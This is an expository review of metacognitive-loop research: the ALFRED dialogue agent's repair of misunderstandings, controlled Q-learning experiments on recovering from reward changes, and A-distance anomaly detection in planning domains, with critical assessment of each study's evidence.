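The group's later dialogue agent, ALFRED, monitors much more than a user's rejections. *Towards domain independent, task oriented, conversational adequacy* gives its full name as Active Logic for Reason Enhanced Dialog. The aim was an agent whose conversation would not break down, even if it was not fluent or free of errors.

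In *A Unified Theory of Acting and Agency for a Universal Interfacing Agent*, Josyula (2005) wanted one agent that could mediate between people and their growing number of complicated electronic devices. The agent, ALFRED, translates English instructions into commands for whichever system it is connected to, and has a dictionary of commands and objects for each system. Josyula described the results of implementing it as "rudimentary".

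ALFRED handles an instruction in stages. It parses the sentence, finds the main verb, matches the verb to a command, works out what objects the command needs, finds those objects in the sentence and sends the finished command. Its expectations cover three things:

- **Time.** Each stage should finish within a reasonable period, and the user should reply before a time limit.
- **Content.** Each stage should produce the right kind of result. The search for a main verb should produce a verb, for example, and a "send" command should end up with a train and a city.
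- **Feedback.** When ALFRED asks a question, the reply should supply the information it asked for.

In McNany and colleagues' notation, ALFRED stores an expectation as expectation(α, t₁, t₂), meaning that it expects the statement α to become true between time steps t₁ and t₂. If t₂ is zero, α should become true at some time after t₁. If t₁ is zero, α should be true from now until t₂, and if both are zero, it should always be true.

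This notation lets ALFRED use active logic to monitor its expectations. ALFRED might believe, for instance, that pauses in the conversation always last less than 100 steps. When a pause goes past 100, ALFRED adds the belief that this pause is not less than 100, and the contradiction rule detects the conflict. Because a failed expectation produces a contradiction, ALFRED needs no separate mechanism to detect it.

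### The word "Metro"

Josyula and colleagues demonstrate ALFRED with an unknown word. The agent knows three trains, Northstar, Bullet and Metroliner, and the user says "Send the Metro to Boston."

ALFRED identifies the "send" command, which needs a train and a city, but it can't find a train in the sentence. This violates a content expectation. ALFRED first checks whether "Metro" is stored as another name for one of its trains. It finds no match, so it asks the user. Because the missing object must be a train, it can ask a specific question: "Which train is Metro?"

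The user replies "Subway". The reply has no verb, so ALFRED's search for a main verb fails. Because ALFRED expects an answer to its question, it reads the reply as "Metro is Subway" and stores that link. It then returns to the original command and fails again, because it cannot identify a train called Subway either. It asks "Which train is Subway?" and the user says "Metroliner". ALFRED then follows the links from Metro to Subway to Metroliner and sends Metroliner to Boston.

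This exchange demonstrates the loop better than the Toronto train example does. ALFRED monitors its own repair, detects that the repair has failed and corrects it, while keeping track of the command that started the exchange. It also uses its information about the command to narrow its question.

ALFRED's reading of one-word replies is a weak point. If the user had answered "Nonsense", the same rule would presumably have made Metro another name for Nonsense, and ALFRED would have asked which train it was. The example doesn't show how ALFRED would handle a complaint, a joke or a new subject in reply to its question.

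In Haidarian and colleagues' account, ALFRED instead says that it doesn't know the word "Metro" and asks what "Metro" means. A program could ask that about any word missing from its dictionary without understanding the rest of the sentence, whereas "Which train is Metro?" shows that ALFRED has worked out what kind of thing the word must refer to. The two wordings could come from different versions of the program, or the later paper could be a loose retelling.

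The version of ALFRED in these examples also didn't distinguish between a word and the thing it names. It stored the name "Metroliner" and the train itself as one item, so it couldn't handle a sentence about the name's first letter. Josyula and colleagues planned to separate the two. Perlis and Cox later reported that the project had assembled three labelled collections of text in which people talk about words, and developed a method for recognising some common forms of such talk. They didn't expect software to be able to recognise the full range in the foreseeable future.

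### A user who says nothing

Silence can mean that the user is thinking, has forgotten the question or has left. An early version of ALFRED treated these cases alike. Whenever a pause exceeded a time limit, it said "Please tell me what to do now" and repeated this at intervals until the user replied or closed the program. McNany and colleagues point out that this is unproductive when the user is always slow or has left.

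Haidarian and colleagues describe a more sensible way for a system to respond when a user doesn't answer its question. The system first repeats the question and, if that doesn't work, asks whether everything is OK. If there is still no reply, it may drop its expectation that the user will answer soon.

The last step is unusual because it changes the expectation and leaves the user alone. McNany and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which ALFRED learns how long a particular user takes to reply. If the limit is 100 steps and the user replies 105 steps after a prompt, ALFRED would raise the limit to 105. This should reduce false alarms with slow users, although one slow reply is weak evidence of how fast someone usually types.

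It isn't clear how much of this was running. Haidarian and colleagues present the sequence as the new system's behaviour, but McNany and colleagues later write that ALFRED "may" track failed prompts and adjust the limit. They do say they had implemented the equivalent for trains, where the program checks whether a choice failed before repeating it.

### Studying how conversations fail

The group chose the Boston, Metro and silence examples itself, but it also studied how people's conversations with machines go wrong. Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, used programs written in AIML, a language for scripting replies to patterns of words, in the chatbot experiments behind the module's dialogue ontologies. According to Perlis and Cox, the goal was for a computer to detect when a person is dissatisfied with a conversation and repair it.

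That is a harder and more useful goal than responding to the word "no", since many dissatisfied users never say it. But Perlis and Cox's final project report does not give the number of participants or describe the tasks. It also gives no count of the failures, so readers cannot tell which were common or how many the ontologies missed.

Li's independent study of a chatbot identified 12 types of situation in which a conversation stopped making progress and 10 types of strategy that users tried in response. Signs that a user was about to leave included three failures in a row and repeatedly rewording a message or changing the subject.

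A metacognitive loop could turn these signs into expectations, such as that a user will not have to reword a request twice in a row. When that expectation fails, the system could ask a question instead of guessing, or transfer the user to a person. Monitoring such expectations would let the system detect dissatisfaction that the user hasn't stated.

### How much a worked dialogue proves

The Toronto run shows that a program can use a rejection to reinterpret a repeated command, which the original TRAINS-96 could not do. The Metro example shows that a program can keep attempting a repair after two failures and still finish the original task. One successful run is enough to support claims of this kind, and Traum and colleagues are right to count the change as an improvement on a system that repeats its mistake indefinitely.

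Neither example shows how often the repair would help real users. That depends on how often people repeat a rejected command word for word instead of naming the train or giving up, and on how often the program misreads a rejection. For example, a user who says "no" because the route is too slow wants the same train on a different line, but the 1999 program would send another train.

Traum and colleagues said that they had run only informal tests and had yet to carry out a detailed evaluation with users. McNany and colleagues had nearly finished a pilot "Wizard of Oz" study of pauses, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Perlis and Cox nevertheless wrote in 2012 that the metacognitive loop had enhanced performance in every type of system the group tried, including the dialogue agent. The published dialogue examples support the weaker claim that the loop handled certain misunderstandings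 that the earlier programs could not.

A proper comparison would give the same tasks to two groups of users, one with the loop switched on and one with it switched off. It would measure how many tasks each group completed, how long they took and how many questions users found unnecessary. The last count matters because each unnecessary question is a false alarm, and the examples contain none. In every example, the user really has been misunderstood or has stopped replying.

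### Clarification by language models

Assistants built on large language models don't need a dictionary entry for every word, so "Metro" would be a much smaller obstacle for them. They can still misjudge what a person means. *A Metacognitive Architecture for ToM Revision in AI Agents* addresses this by combining language models with older knowledge-based methods. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, here the agent's interpretation of a user's mental states and characteristics. As in the social agent SAMI, a separate metacognitive layer revises that interpretation, here using a model of the agent's tasks, methods and knowledge.

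The 1999 program did something similar on a small scale when it revised its belief about which train the user wanted. But revising an interpretation after a mistake is a different skill from noticing, before acting, that a request has two reasonable meanings. An assistant could be good at the first and poor at the second, in which case it would fix its errors only after the user found them.

Measuring the second skill requires both the share of ambiguous requests that the assistant asks about and the share of clear requests that it asks about needlessly. The first figure alone is misleading, because an assistant that asks about every request would score 100%.

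The value of clarifying questions also depends heavily on how common ambiguity is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 requests are ambiguous, and that an assistant asks questions about 8 of the ambiguous requests and 18 (20%) of the clear ones. Then 18 of its 26 questions, or 69%, are unnecessary. By the same reasoning as in the formula for false alarms, the questions are worth asking only if a useful one saves the user more than 2.25 times as much trouble as a needless one causes.

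## Controlled experiments with reinforcement learners

In 2006, Anderson and colleagues ran reinforcement learners with and without a metacognitive loop through the same sudden changes, which gave a measure of the loop's effect that the dialogue examples lack. The best version of the loop raised average performance by about 7%. The loop helped most after severe changes, and some versions lowered performance after slight ones.

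### How Q-learning works

The host in these experiments is a Q-learner, like the example used for the general-purpose module. It keeps its reward estimates in a table, with one number, called a Q value, for each action in each state. Its policy is to take the action with the highest Q value in its current state.

After each action, the learner updates one entry in the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

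- **s** is the state the learner was in, and **a** is the action it took.
- **r** is the reward it received, if any.
- **s′** is the state it ended up in, and **max Q(s′, b)** is the Q value of the best action available there.
- **α** is the learning rate, which Anderson and colleagues set at 0.5.
- **γ** is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. They set it at 0.9.

The part in square brackets is the gap between what the learner just experienced and what it predicted. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update halves that gap.

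Suppose the learner is next to a reward of 10, every Q value is still zero, and reaching a reward ends the trip. The first time it steps onto the reward, the Q value of that step rises from 0 to 5. The next two visits raise it to 7.5 and then 8.75. The first visit also makes a move into the square next to the reward worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the Q value of that move rises from 0 to 2.25 the next time the learner makes it. Repeated trips spread the reward's value to earlier steps, until the steps along the best route have Q values of about 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, counting back from the reward.

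The exploration rate, ε, was normally 0.05, so one action in twenty was random.

Q-learning eventually finds the best policy in a world that doesn't change, and it finds a nearly optimal one in a world that changes slowly. The experiments tested how well it copes with an abrupt change.

### The grid and the switch

The world was an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners, (1, 1) and (8, 8). The learner could move in four directions. Whenever it reached a reward, the program moved it to a random square without a reward.

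Each run started with one of six pairs of rewards: [10, −10], [25, 5], [35, 15], [19, 21], [15, 35] or [5, 25]. The learner took 10,000 actions, enough to develop a very good but not optimal policy. The rewards then switched to a different pair, such as [−10, 10], and the learner took another 10,000 actions. This gave 22 perturbations, excluding duplicates. Anderson and colleagues ran each one 20 times, for a total of 440 runs per version of the learner, and averaged the results.

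They accept that this is a relatively simple world, but argue that a grid is only a way of laying out states and the moves between them. The same 64 states could represent a treasure hunt in which a player has to climb a waterfall, pick up keys and open doors in the right order. They also assume that recovery gets harder as a world gets more complex, so if a learner has trouble with perturbations even in a simple grid, the problem is probably common.

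This is a reasonable argument that the problem is real, but it doesn't show that the same repairs would work in a bigger world. Throwing away a whole policy is practical when there are only 64 squares. In a world with millions of states, relearning everything could hurt performance far more than the original change did.

### Measuring performance and the size of a change

Anderson and colleagues defined performance as the learner's average reward per action divided by the ideal average, which the learner would get by following the best policy with no random actions. For the rewards [10, −10], the best policy is always to head for the 10. The average distance from a starting square is seven moves, so the ideal is 10/7, or 1.43 per action. A learner that averages 0.71 in this world has a performance of about 0.5. Dividing by the ideal allows comparison between worlds with different rewards.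 Post-perturbation performance is the average over all actions after the switch.

They estimated the size of a change with another formula:

Degree of perturbation = T/16 + 3V⁺ + V⁻

Here T is the number of squares where the learner should now head for the other reward. V⁺ is the number of rewards that change from negative to positive, and V⁻ is the number that change from positive to negative.

The most severe change, from [10, −10] to [−10, 10], has a degree of 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The best direction changes in all 64 squares, which contributes 64/16 = 4. One reward becomes positive, which adds 3, and the other becomes negative, which adds 1. The switch from [19, 21] to [21, 19] has a degree of 0 because it is too small to change the best direction in any square.

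A negative reward that turns positive gets extra weight because the learner has learned to avoid it. The learner discovers the change only if it makes a random move into the corner that holds the reward. The chance that it starts a trip next to that corner and immediately makes this move is 2/62 × 0.05 × 1/4, or about 1 in 2,500. It could also wander there from further away, but Anderson and colleagues conclude that the overall chance is still low.

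A positive reward that turns negative causes a different problem. The learner soon avoids the corner itself, but the squares around it still have high Q values from the old reward. Until updates to the table lower those values, the learner is drawn towards an area that no longer has a positive reward.

These are good reasons to count changes of sign, although they don't explain why one kind should weigh exactly three times as much as the other. The degree also doesn't directly measure harm. A switch from [10, −10] to [25, 5] has a degree of 3, because the −10 becomes positive. But the reward at (1, 1) has gone up and the best policy is still to head there from every square, so a learner that ignored the change would lose nothing.

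Over the 22 cases, the standard Q-learner did worse as the degree of perturbation increased, with a correlation of −0.85. Q-learning therefore adapts to change, but much better to some changes than to others.

### Three strikes and start again

Anderson and colleagues began with the simplest loop they could think of. If the learner failed to get the reward it expected three times in a row, it threw out its policy and started learning from scratch. All its other settings were the same as the standard learner's.

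This "simple" version performed about equally well after every kind of change. That makes sense, because a learner that starts again should recover about as quickly as it first learned, whatever the old rewards were. But it was sometimes slow to detect that it needed to start again, because of its update rule. Suppose the 10 in one corner becomes −10. One visit cuts the Q value of that step into the corner from about 10 to 0, so the learner tries entering from the corner's other neighbouring square, which cuts the Q value of that step to 0 as well. The learner has now received two unexpectedly low rewards, and it will get the third only if a random move takes it back into the corner.

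The advantage of simple MCL over the standard learner grew with the degree of perturbation, with a correlation of 0.79 between the degree and the ratio of their performances. This is not really a separate finding from the −0.85, because the ratio has to rise if one learner performs about equally well in every case and the other gets worse as perturbations get bigger.

After slight changes, simple MCL did worse than the standard learner. When the rewards switched from [19, 21] to [21, 19], it discarded a policy that was still good and performed poorly while it relearned much the same one.

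The "sensitive" version addressed the slow detection. It kept the three-strikes rule and the response of starting again, but it counted any of these events as a strike:

- a reward that was different from the expected one
- a gap between rewards that was three times as long as expected
- a fall in average reward per action to 85% of the expected level

Sensitive MCL reacted faster than simple MCL to severe changes and performed better after them. In other cases it performed about the same or very slightly worse, because it overreacted to minor problems. Some learners went through three or four policies in a single run, although the experimenters had changed the world only once. The rewards contained no randomness, so a learner in a noisier world would probably have had more false alarms.

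### Exploring instead of starting again

A gentler response is to keep the policy and explore more for a while. Anderson and colleagues tested two learners that did this, both with the sensitive version's triggers. After three strikes, each raised its exploration rate from 0.05 to 0.8. The "steady ε" learner kept the rate there for 2,000 actions and then returned it to 0.05, while the "decaying ε" learner reduced it gradually to 0.05 over the same period.

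An exploration rate of 0.8 is very high. The learner deliberately follows its policy only 20% of the time. Since a quarter of its random moves also match the policy, it takes its best-rated action about 40% of the time. It gathers plenty of information this way but collects little reward.

### Scoring the seriousness of a change

The results so far suggested that a learner should start again after a severe change and explore after a slight one, which requires telling the two apart. The "sophisticated" version also waited for three anomalies, but scored the seriousness of each before choosing a response.

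| Anomaly | Score |
|---|---|
| The time to a reward is three times the average | 2 |
| Average performance is below 80% of the expected level | 2 |
| A reward changes from negative to positive | 4 |
| A reward changes from positive to negative, and was expected to be above average | 4 |
| A reward changes from positive to negative, and was not expected to be above average | 2 |
| An above-average reward falls to less than 75% of its expected value, but keeps its sign | 3 |
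| Any other unexpected reward | 1 |

If the three scores totaled more than 7, the learner discarded its policy and started again. Otherwise, it kept its policy, raised ε by a tenth of the total and let it decay over 2,000 actions. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 2 total 8, so the learner would start again, while scores of 4, 2 and 1 total 7, so it would raise ε from 0.05 to 0.75.

Two waiting periods made this version respond less readily. It ignored any anomaly involving delays or poor average performance that came within 50 actions of an earlier one. After any response, it waited 2,000 actions before responding again, to give the repair time to work.

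Sophisticated MCL had the best overall average, but it sometimes did worse than sensitive MCL after severe changes, especially those in which a reward changed sign. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to partial information. A learner that avoids one corner can't find out that the reward there has improved, so it may underestimate how much the world has changed and explore when it should start again.

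The scores make this mistake more likely. Three anomalies about delays and poor performance add up to only 6, so the learner won't throw out its policy on that evidence alone, no matter how long it goes without a reward. Anderson and Perlis had explained in 2005 that the loop at first treated a long delay as a sign that the learner was stuck in a cycle between states, a mild problem that a little extra exploration could fix. They said the loop would trigger a full relearning if this didn't work, but the scores in the 2006 paper include no rule for that.

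The low score for delays is also surprising because Anderson and Perlis had found that the time between rewards was an extremely important sign of how well a learner was doing. They had found average reward per action much less useful, yet both anomalies score 2.

Anderson and colleagues suggested forcing the learner to visit particular states after an anomaly, whatever its policy recommended. They also mentioned Leslie Kaelbling's proposal to favour actions the learner has rarely tried. They tested neither idea in 2006, but *DARLING* (2026) describes a learner that regularly sets aside time for random probing to detect changes it would miss by following its policy.

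### Last on one measure, first on another

Here are the averages for all six learners. A dash means that the 2006 paper gives no figure.

| Learner | All 10,000 actions after the change | Difference from standard | Last 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 0.530 | | 0.60 |
| Simple MCL | 0.545 | +2.8% | – |
| Sensitive MCL | 0.546 | +3.0% | 0.64 |
| Steady ε | 0.510 | −3.8% | 0.70 |
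| Decaying ε | 0.526 | −0.8% | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated MCL | 0.567 | +7.0% | – |

Steady ε has the worst average reward over the whole period but the best at the end. While ε is 0.8, the learner collects little reward because it is mostly exploring the grid. This exploration gives it a more accurate table than the other learners have, and it makes better use of that table once ε returns to 0.05.

The two sets of averages can be used to estimate when exploration would have made up for the reward it lost earlier. One unit here is the reward from one action at ideal performance. Over 10,000 actions, the standard learner collected 0.530 × 10,000 = 5,300 units and steady ε collected 5,100. But in the last 2,000 actions, steady ε collected about 1,400 units and the standard learner 1,200. Steady ε was therefore about 400 units behind after 8,000 actions and had made up half of that by the end. At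 the same rate, it would have caught up after another 2,000 actions.

If the experiment had lasted 15,000 actions after the change, steady ε would probably have beaten the standard learner on both measures. Steady ε might have needed somewhat more than 12,000 actions to catch up, because the standard learner was still learning. Anderson and colleagues also expected the benefit of early exploration to appear in a longer run.

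The ranking therefore depends on how long a system will operate before the next change. Spending most of an hour exploring is reasonable for a robot that will work in the same building for years, but not for one whose surroundings change every hour. The end-of-run average for sophisticated MCL is missing, so it is impossible to tell whether steady ε would eventually have overtaken it as well.

### What produced the 7%?

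The overall gain is modest partly because it weights all 22 perturbations equally, averaging large gains after severe changes with small gains and losses elsewhere. The loop would look worse if most changes were slight and better if rewards often changed sign. The paper gives no reason to think that this mix is typical of the problems a real system would face. It also reports the averages without any measure of how much the runs varied, which makes it hard to judge a difference as small as the one between simple and sensitive MCL.

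Anderson and colleagues conclude that, in general, a learner that notes anomalies, assesses them and varies its response does better than one that ignores them or always responds in the same way. The averages fit this conclusion, as sensitive MCL, which always starts again, gains 0.016 over the standard learner, and sophisticated MCL gains another 0.021.

Sophisticated MCL assessed anomalies differently from sensitive MCL, but it also had the two waiting periods and required a larger fall in average performance before reacting. Sensitive MCL's main weakness was that it threw out its policy too readily, and a waiting period alone could have fixed much of that. The experiment is therefore better evidence for sophisticated MCL as a whole than for its assess stage. Adding the same waiting periods to sensitive MCL would have shown how much of the extra gain came from assessing the anomalies.

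Some of the gain may come from increased exploration itself rather than from handling change. When the rewards switched, the learners had a good policy but not the best one, and the standard learner explored with just 5% of its actions. Any response that increased exploration could therefore have improved the policy even without the switch. The high scores of both ε learners at the end of the runs make this quite plausible. Running every version for the full 20,000 actions without a switch would separate this benefit from recovery after a perturbation.

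The comparison also favoured the loop because Anderson and colleagues tried five versions of it, improving them as they went along, but gave the standard learner only one exploration rate. They chose the loop's thresholds by hand, including the three strikes, the score of 7 and the waiting periods. They don't report testing the final version on new perturbations, so the thresholds may suit these 22 better than others. A fairer comparison would have included standard learners with several exploration rates.

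Another useful control is a learner that restarts at random times. If it did nearly as well as simple MCL, then most of MCL's benefit would come from restarting, and detecting the change would matter less. The 2006 study has no such control, but *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) compares learners that detect changes with others that restart at random.

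The result for severe changes still stands. When the two rewards swapped signs, the standard learner had a policy that was wrong in every square, and the learner that started again recovered much better. A slightly different threshold seems unlikely to reverse that. The evidence is weaker for the claim that a loop can reliably choose the right response to a change of any size.

Starting again is also a crude way to recover, since some of the old policy may still be right. Anderson and colleagues suggested clearing only selected parts of the table but did not test this. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues tested partial and selective resets in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

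### Conflicting accounts of mid-range changes

According to the 2006 paper, sophisticated MCL did as well as or better than standard Q-learning in all cases. Haidarian and colleagues described the same experiments less favourably in 2010, writing that sophisticated MCL did better overall "despite some under-performance in response to mid-range perturbations". Anderson and colleagues had used almost the same words in a 2007 summary.

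The inconsistency was already present in 2005, when Anderson and Perlis reported that a learner with the loop could always perform at least as well as a standard one, but a few paragraphs later mentioned its losses after mid-range changes. The losses in that paper could conceivably be relative to another version of the loop, but the later summaries clearly compare the loop with standard learners.

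The admission is more believable than the claim of no losses, since the group had no reason to invent a weakness and repeated the admission for five years. The scoring rules suggest how such losses could happen. When the rewards change from [10, −10] to [25, 5], the learner gets 25 where it expected 10. Each surprise scores 1, and after three the learner raises ε from 0.05 to 0.35. The best direction hasn't changed in any square, so the extra exploration takes the learner away from a reward that has just become more valuable.

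The same rules apply to the trivial switch from [19, 21] to [21, 19], where three anomalies again raise ε to 0.35. The group writes in its summaries that the smarter loop could choose to do nothing, but under the published rules it does nothing only while it waits for a third anomaly or during one of its waiting periods. Once it has assessed three anomalies, the mildest response available is to explore more. The best response to a very small change is often none, and every needless response counts against the loop in the group's value formula.

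### Other learning methods

Anderson and colleagues also ran similar experiments with SARSA and prioritized sweeping. SARSA is close to Q-learning, but it updates its estimates using the action the learner takes next instead of the best one. Prioritized sweeping builds a model of the world and concentrates its updates on the states where they will make the most difference.

They report that both methods performed very similarly to Q-learning after a perturbation, and conclude that both "would benefit equally from MCL enhancement", but they give no figures for either method with MCL. Methods that respond similarly to a perturbation may not benefit equally from MCL, particularly prioritized sweeping, which has to correct a model as well as a table. The group's later summaries list all three methods together, which could suggest that the evidence is equally strong for each, but the detailed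 results are for Q-learning only.

### Could a programmer have built it in?

A sceptic might say that resetting a table after three worse-than-expected results is not very metacognitive. Schmill and colleagues largely conceded this in 2008 when they admitted that a programmer could have built the metacognition into such a simple learner, which blurs the line between the object level and the meta level.

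The scoring rules give the highest scores to changes in the sign of a reward, which the experimenters knew would cause the most trouble. The learner did not discover this itself. Early metacognitive loops typically relied on detailed knowledge of their host systems, as Schmill and colleagues acknowledged in 2007.

They replied that metacognition can only be as interesting as the abilities of its host. To show the benefits of metacognition clearly, a system must have significant choices to make at the meta level, and those choices must improve its overall performance. They were building the simulated Mars rover to provide such choices. It had seven actions and a total of eight sensors and state variables, and the researchers could disrupt it by blocking a route or making a sensor malfunction.

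This reply is sensible, but it only describes a better test, so it can't strengthen the 2006 results. Those results don't depend on whether the loop was a separate module. A learner that monitors its own rewards and starts again when they collapse will recover faster from a severe change, even if a programmer wrote every rule into the learner itself. The grid experiments could not test whether a general-purpose loop would find a suitable repair for a host whose failures nobody had listed.

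## Tests of how well systems detect change

A metacognitive loop can only repair a problem it has detected. In the grid experiments, Anderson and colleagues measured detection and repair together, so a poor result could have come from either. Testing detection separately is simpler. An experimenter introduces a change at a known point, records when the detector raises an alarm, and counts the mistakes.

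These tests measure a detector's recall, the share of anomalous observations it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A sensitive detector reacts early and has high recall, but it raises more false alarms, which lowers its precision. Between 2012 and 2014, members of the Maryland group measured this trade-off using a statistic called the A-distance.

### The A-distance

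Most of the loop's detectors compare an observation with a stated expectation. For example, in Josyula, Robertson and Cox's workshop report (2013), *2013 Annual Conference on Advances in Cognitive Systems*, an imaginary robot called Robbie expects to cross ten metres of corridor in a certain time, and looks for another route when clutter makes the trip take far longer.

A statistical detector's only expectation is that new data will have the same distribution as earlier data, so nobody has to state the right time. This partly answers the objection that somebody has to supply the loop's expectations, although somebody must still choose what to measure and provide a sample of normal data.

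Daniel Kifer, Shai Ben-David and Johannes Gehrke introduced the A-distance in 2004 as a way to compare two distributions. The user first chooses a family of sets, such as "exactly 0" or "between 2 and 5". The A-distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set in the family:

d(P, P′) = 2 · max |P(A) − P′(A)|

P is the earlier distribution, P′ is the later one, and A is a set in the family. The distance is 0 if the distributions agree on every set, and it can't exceed 2. The detector raises an alarm when the distance is above a chosen threshold, ε (not the exploration rate).

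Suppose, with invented numbers, that a depot records how many packages arrive each hour.

| Packages in an hour | Earlier probability | Later probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the family contains only the four single numbers, the largest difference is 0.15 and the A-distance is 0.30. Adding the set "0 or 1", whose probability has risen from 0.70 to 0.90, increases the A-distance to 0.40. With a threshold of 0.35, only the second family would raise an alarm, so the choice of family affects what the detector can find.

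### Monitoring a program's own certainty

Cox, Oates and colleagues (2012), in *Noting Anomalies in Streams of Symbolic Predicates Using A-Distance*, explain the appeal of this method with the example of a search-and-rescue robot. A program trained in a laboratory finds people in the robot's camera images. The robot then enters a building full of smoke and finds none of the ten people thought to be inside. The smoke may have spoiled the images, but the robot could also have damaged wheels, or the people may already be safe, and nobody is there to tell the robot which explanation is correct.

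An earlier experiment by Mark Dredze, Oates and Christine Piatko suggested a solution. They trained a program to judge whether DVD reviews were favourable, then gave it 500 more DVD reviews followed by 1,500 reviews of electronics. After the switch, the program became less accurate and its margins, which measure its confidence in each judgment, fell. The A-distance could detect the problem from the margins alone, without the right answers needed to check accuracy.

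This is self-monitoring in the full sense, because the detector tracks the program's own behaviour. A change in the margins also points to the likely cause, unfamiliar input. But falling certainty is only a proxy for falling accuracy. If a program is confidently wrong about unfamiliar input, its margins will stay high and the detector will miss the problem.

### Turning facts into numbers

The A-distance is calculated from numbers, but planning programs describe the world with facts such as "Truck B is at Airport B". Cox and colleagues converted these facts to numbers by counting how many there were of each kind, ignoring which truck or airport each fact was about.

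Their example is a delivery world with trucks, planes and packages. One package has to leave a truck, board a plane, fly to another city and leave the plane:

| After this step | Trucks at a place | Planes at an airport | Packages at a place | Packages in a truck | Packages in a plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unload the truck | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Load the plane | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
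| Fly | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unload the plane | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each column becomes a stream of numbers. Because plans are supposed to change the world, the detector tracks the change in each count from one step to the next rather than the count itself. It compares a fixed window of normal data with a sliding window of the latest data, and raises an alarm if any stream's A-distance is above the threshold. Each window covers 100 observations, enough for about five to ten plans.

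The table also shows that the counts don't record where things are. They are the same before and after the flight, and the final row is identical to the second even though the package is now in a different city. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that if planes went unserviced at just one airport, the pattern of counts might not change. Monitoring every individual fact would fix this, but they thought it would take too many resources.

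### A strike and a missing move

Cox and colleagues tested the detector in the delivery world and in blocksworld, a standard test domain in which a program rearranges stacks of blocks. They used the Prodigy/Agent planner to solve randomly generated problems with up to five packages or eight blocks. To create anomalies, they removed one action from each domain and ran the planner again. In the delivery world, the planner could no longer unload planes, which they compare to a dockworkers' strike. In blocksworld, it could no longer unstack blocks.

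They then joined the plans into long sequences, each starting with normal plans so that the detector could learn what was normal. A delivery sequence had 828 plans, including a stretch of 74 that could contain anomalies. A blocksworld sequence had 686, with a stretch of 98. The stretch could start at any of ten positions, and the share of anomalous plans in it varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. This gave 110 sequences per trial, and they ran ten trials in each domain.

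The first analysis in *Anomaly Detection for Symbolic Representations* (Cox, Paisner and colleagues, 2014) counted a success if the first alarm fell within the anomalous stretch, or if there was no alarm when the stretch contained only normal plans. The paper reports a best average accuracy of 67.64% in blocksworld, at a threshold of 0.35, and 62.5% in the delivery world, at 0.30.

These averages include very faint anomalies. With a high threshold, accuracy was at or near 100% when most plans in the stretch were anomalous, but it dropped quickly as anomalous plans became rarer. Lower thresholds worked over a wider range but were less accurate at the two extremes. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 9%, because one in eleven sequences has no anomaly. The A-distance therefore detected real changes, although no single threshold worked well for both strong and faint ones.

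Chance variation explains part of the difficulty. Suppose an event happens half the time, the observations are independent, and nothing has changed. The difference between the event's frequencies in two windows of 100 observations has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which the formula doubles to 0.14. A threshold of 0.30 is only about two standard deviations from zero, and each sequence gives the detector thousands of chances to cross it.

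### Late alarms and lingering alarms

The second analysis scored every observation separately. Recall was very good for strong anomalies, but at most thresholds it was below 0.1 when fewer than half of the plans in the stretch were anomalous. Strangely, precision at most thresholds was highest for anomalies of medium strength and lower for the strongest ones.

Cox and colleagues attribute this to the delay built into a sliding window. The detector needs to collect enough anomalous data before it can raise an alarm. Once the world is back to normal, the window still holds anomalous data for a while, so the alarm continues. A stronger anomaly makes the alarm last longer.

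A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. If a fraction f of the window is anomalous and the anomaly changes the probability of some event by Δ, the A-distance is about 2fΔ. With a threshold of 0.30 and a window of 100:

- If Δ is 0.2, the alarm starts after 76 anomalous observations and lasts for 24 observations after the anomaly ends.
- If Δ is 0.5, it starts after 31 anomalous observations and lasts for 69 observations after the anomaly ends.

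The detector catches the stronger anomaly sooner but produces nearly three times as many false alarms afterwards. These may be less harmful to a metacognitive loop than you might expect from their number, because they all belong to one continuous alarm, and a loop that responds once and then waits would ignore most of them. The delay before the alarm starts could matter more, because a robot can do a lot of damage in 76 steps. A shorter window would let the detector react faster, but the frequencies it measures would vary more by chance.

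The second analysis covers 490,076,400 observations in blocksworld and 599,797,440 in the delivery world, counting each data point twelve times, once for every threshold tested. The sequences are reshuffled versions of the same pool of plans, and each domain has only one kind of anomaly, the complete removal of one action. The experiments measure that case precisely but provide little evidence about others, such as an action that becomes slow or unreliable.

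The experiments tested only changes in the world that the detector observed. Cox and colleagues expected the method to work equally well on a system's record of its own planning, but hadn't tested this. The note stage of the loop also needs to detect changes in the world, so the results are evidence for that stage, but not for monitoring a system's own reasoning.

### A threshold set by normal data

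The metacognitive loop is meant to handle unexpected anomalies, so a threshold chosen after seeing the anomalies is of little use to it. In *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*, Paisner, Perlis and Cox used normal data to set the threshold instead. At each step, they treated the A-distances of all the streams as a point in a space with one dimension per stream. A network learned a set of typical points, called nodes, and added a new node whenever a point was too far from the existing ones.

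The researchers first ran the network on normal data. They set the limit to the distance between the origin, where every A-distance is zero, and the node farthest from it. When they later ran the network on mixed data, they counted an observation as anomalous if its nearest node was farther from the origin than the limit. A domain whose normal data vary a lot therefore gets a higher limit automatically.

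The test data contained 500 normal plans and one or two stretches of 100 plans in which the planner couldn't unload planes or couldn't unload trucks. Paisner and colleagues ran fifty trials for each combination of data set and anomaly strength. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall. The network did slightly worse than the best hand-picked threshold on every data set, but that threshold had an advantage because the researchers chose it using the anomalies themselves.

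That's a good result for a system that has no access to the anomalies in advance. The network still needs some hand-picked settings, including how far away a point must be to get a new node, how fast nodes move and when to delete them.
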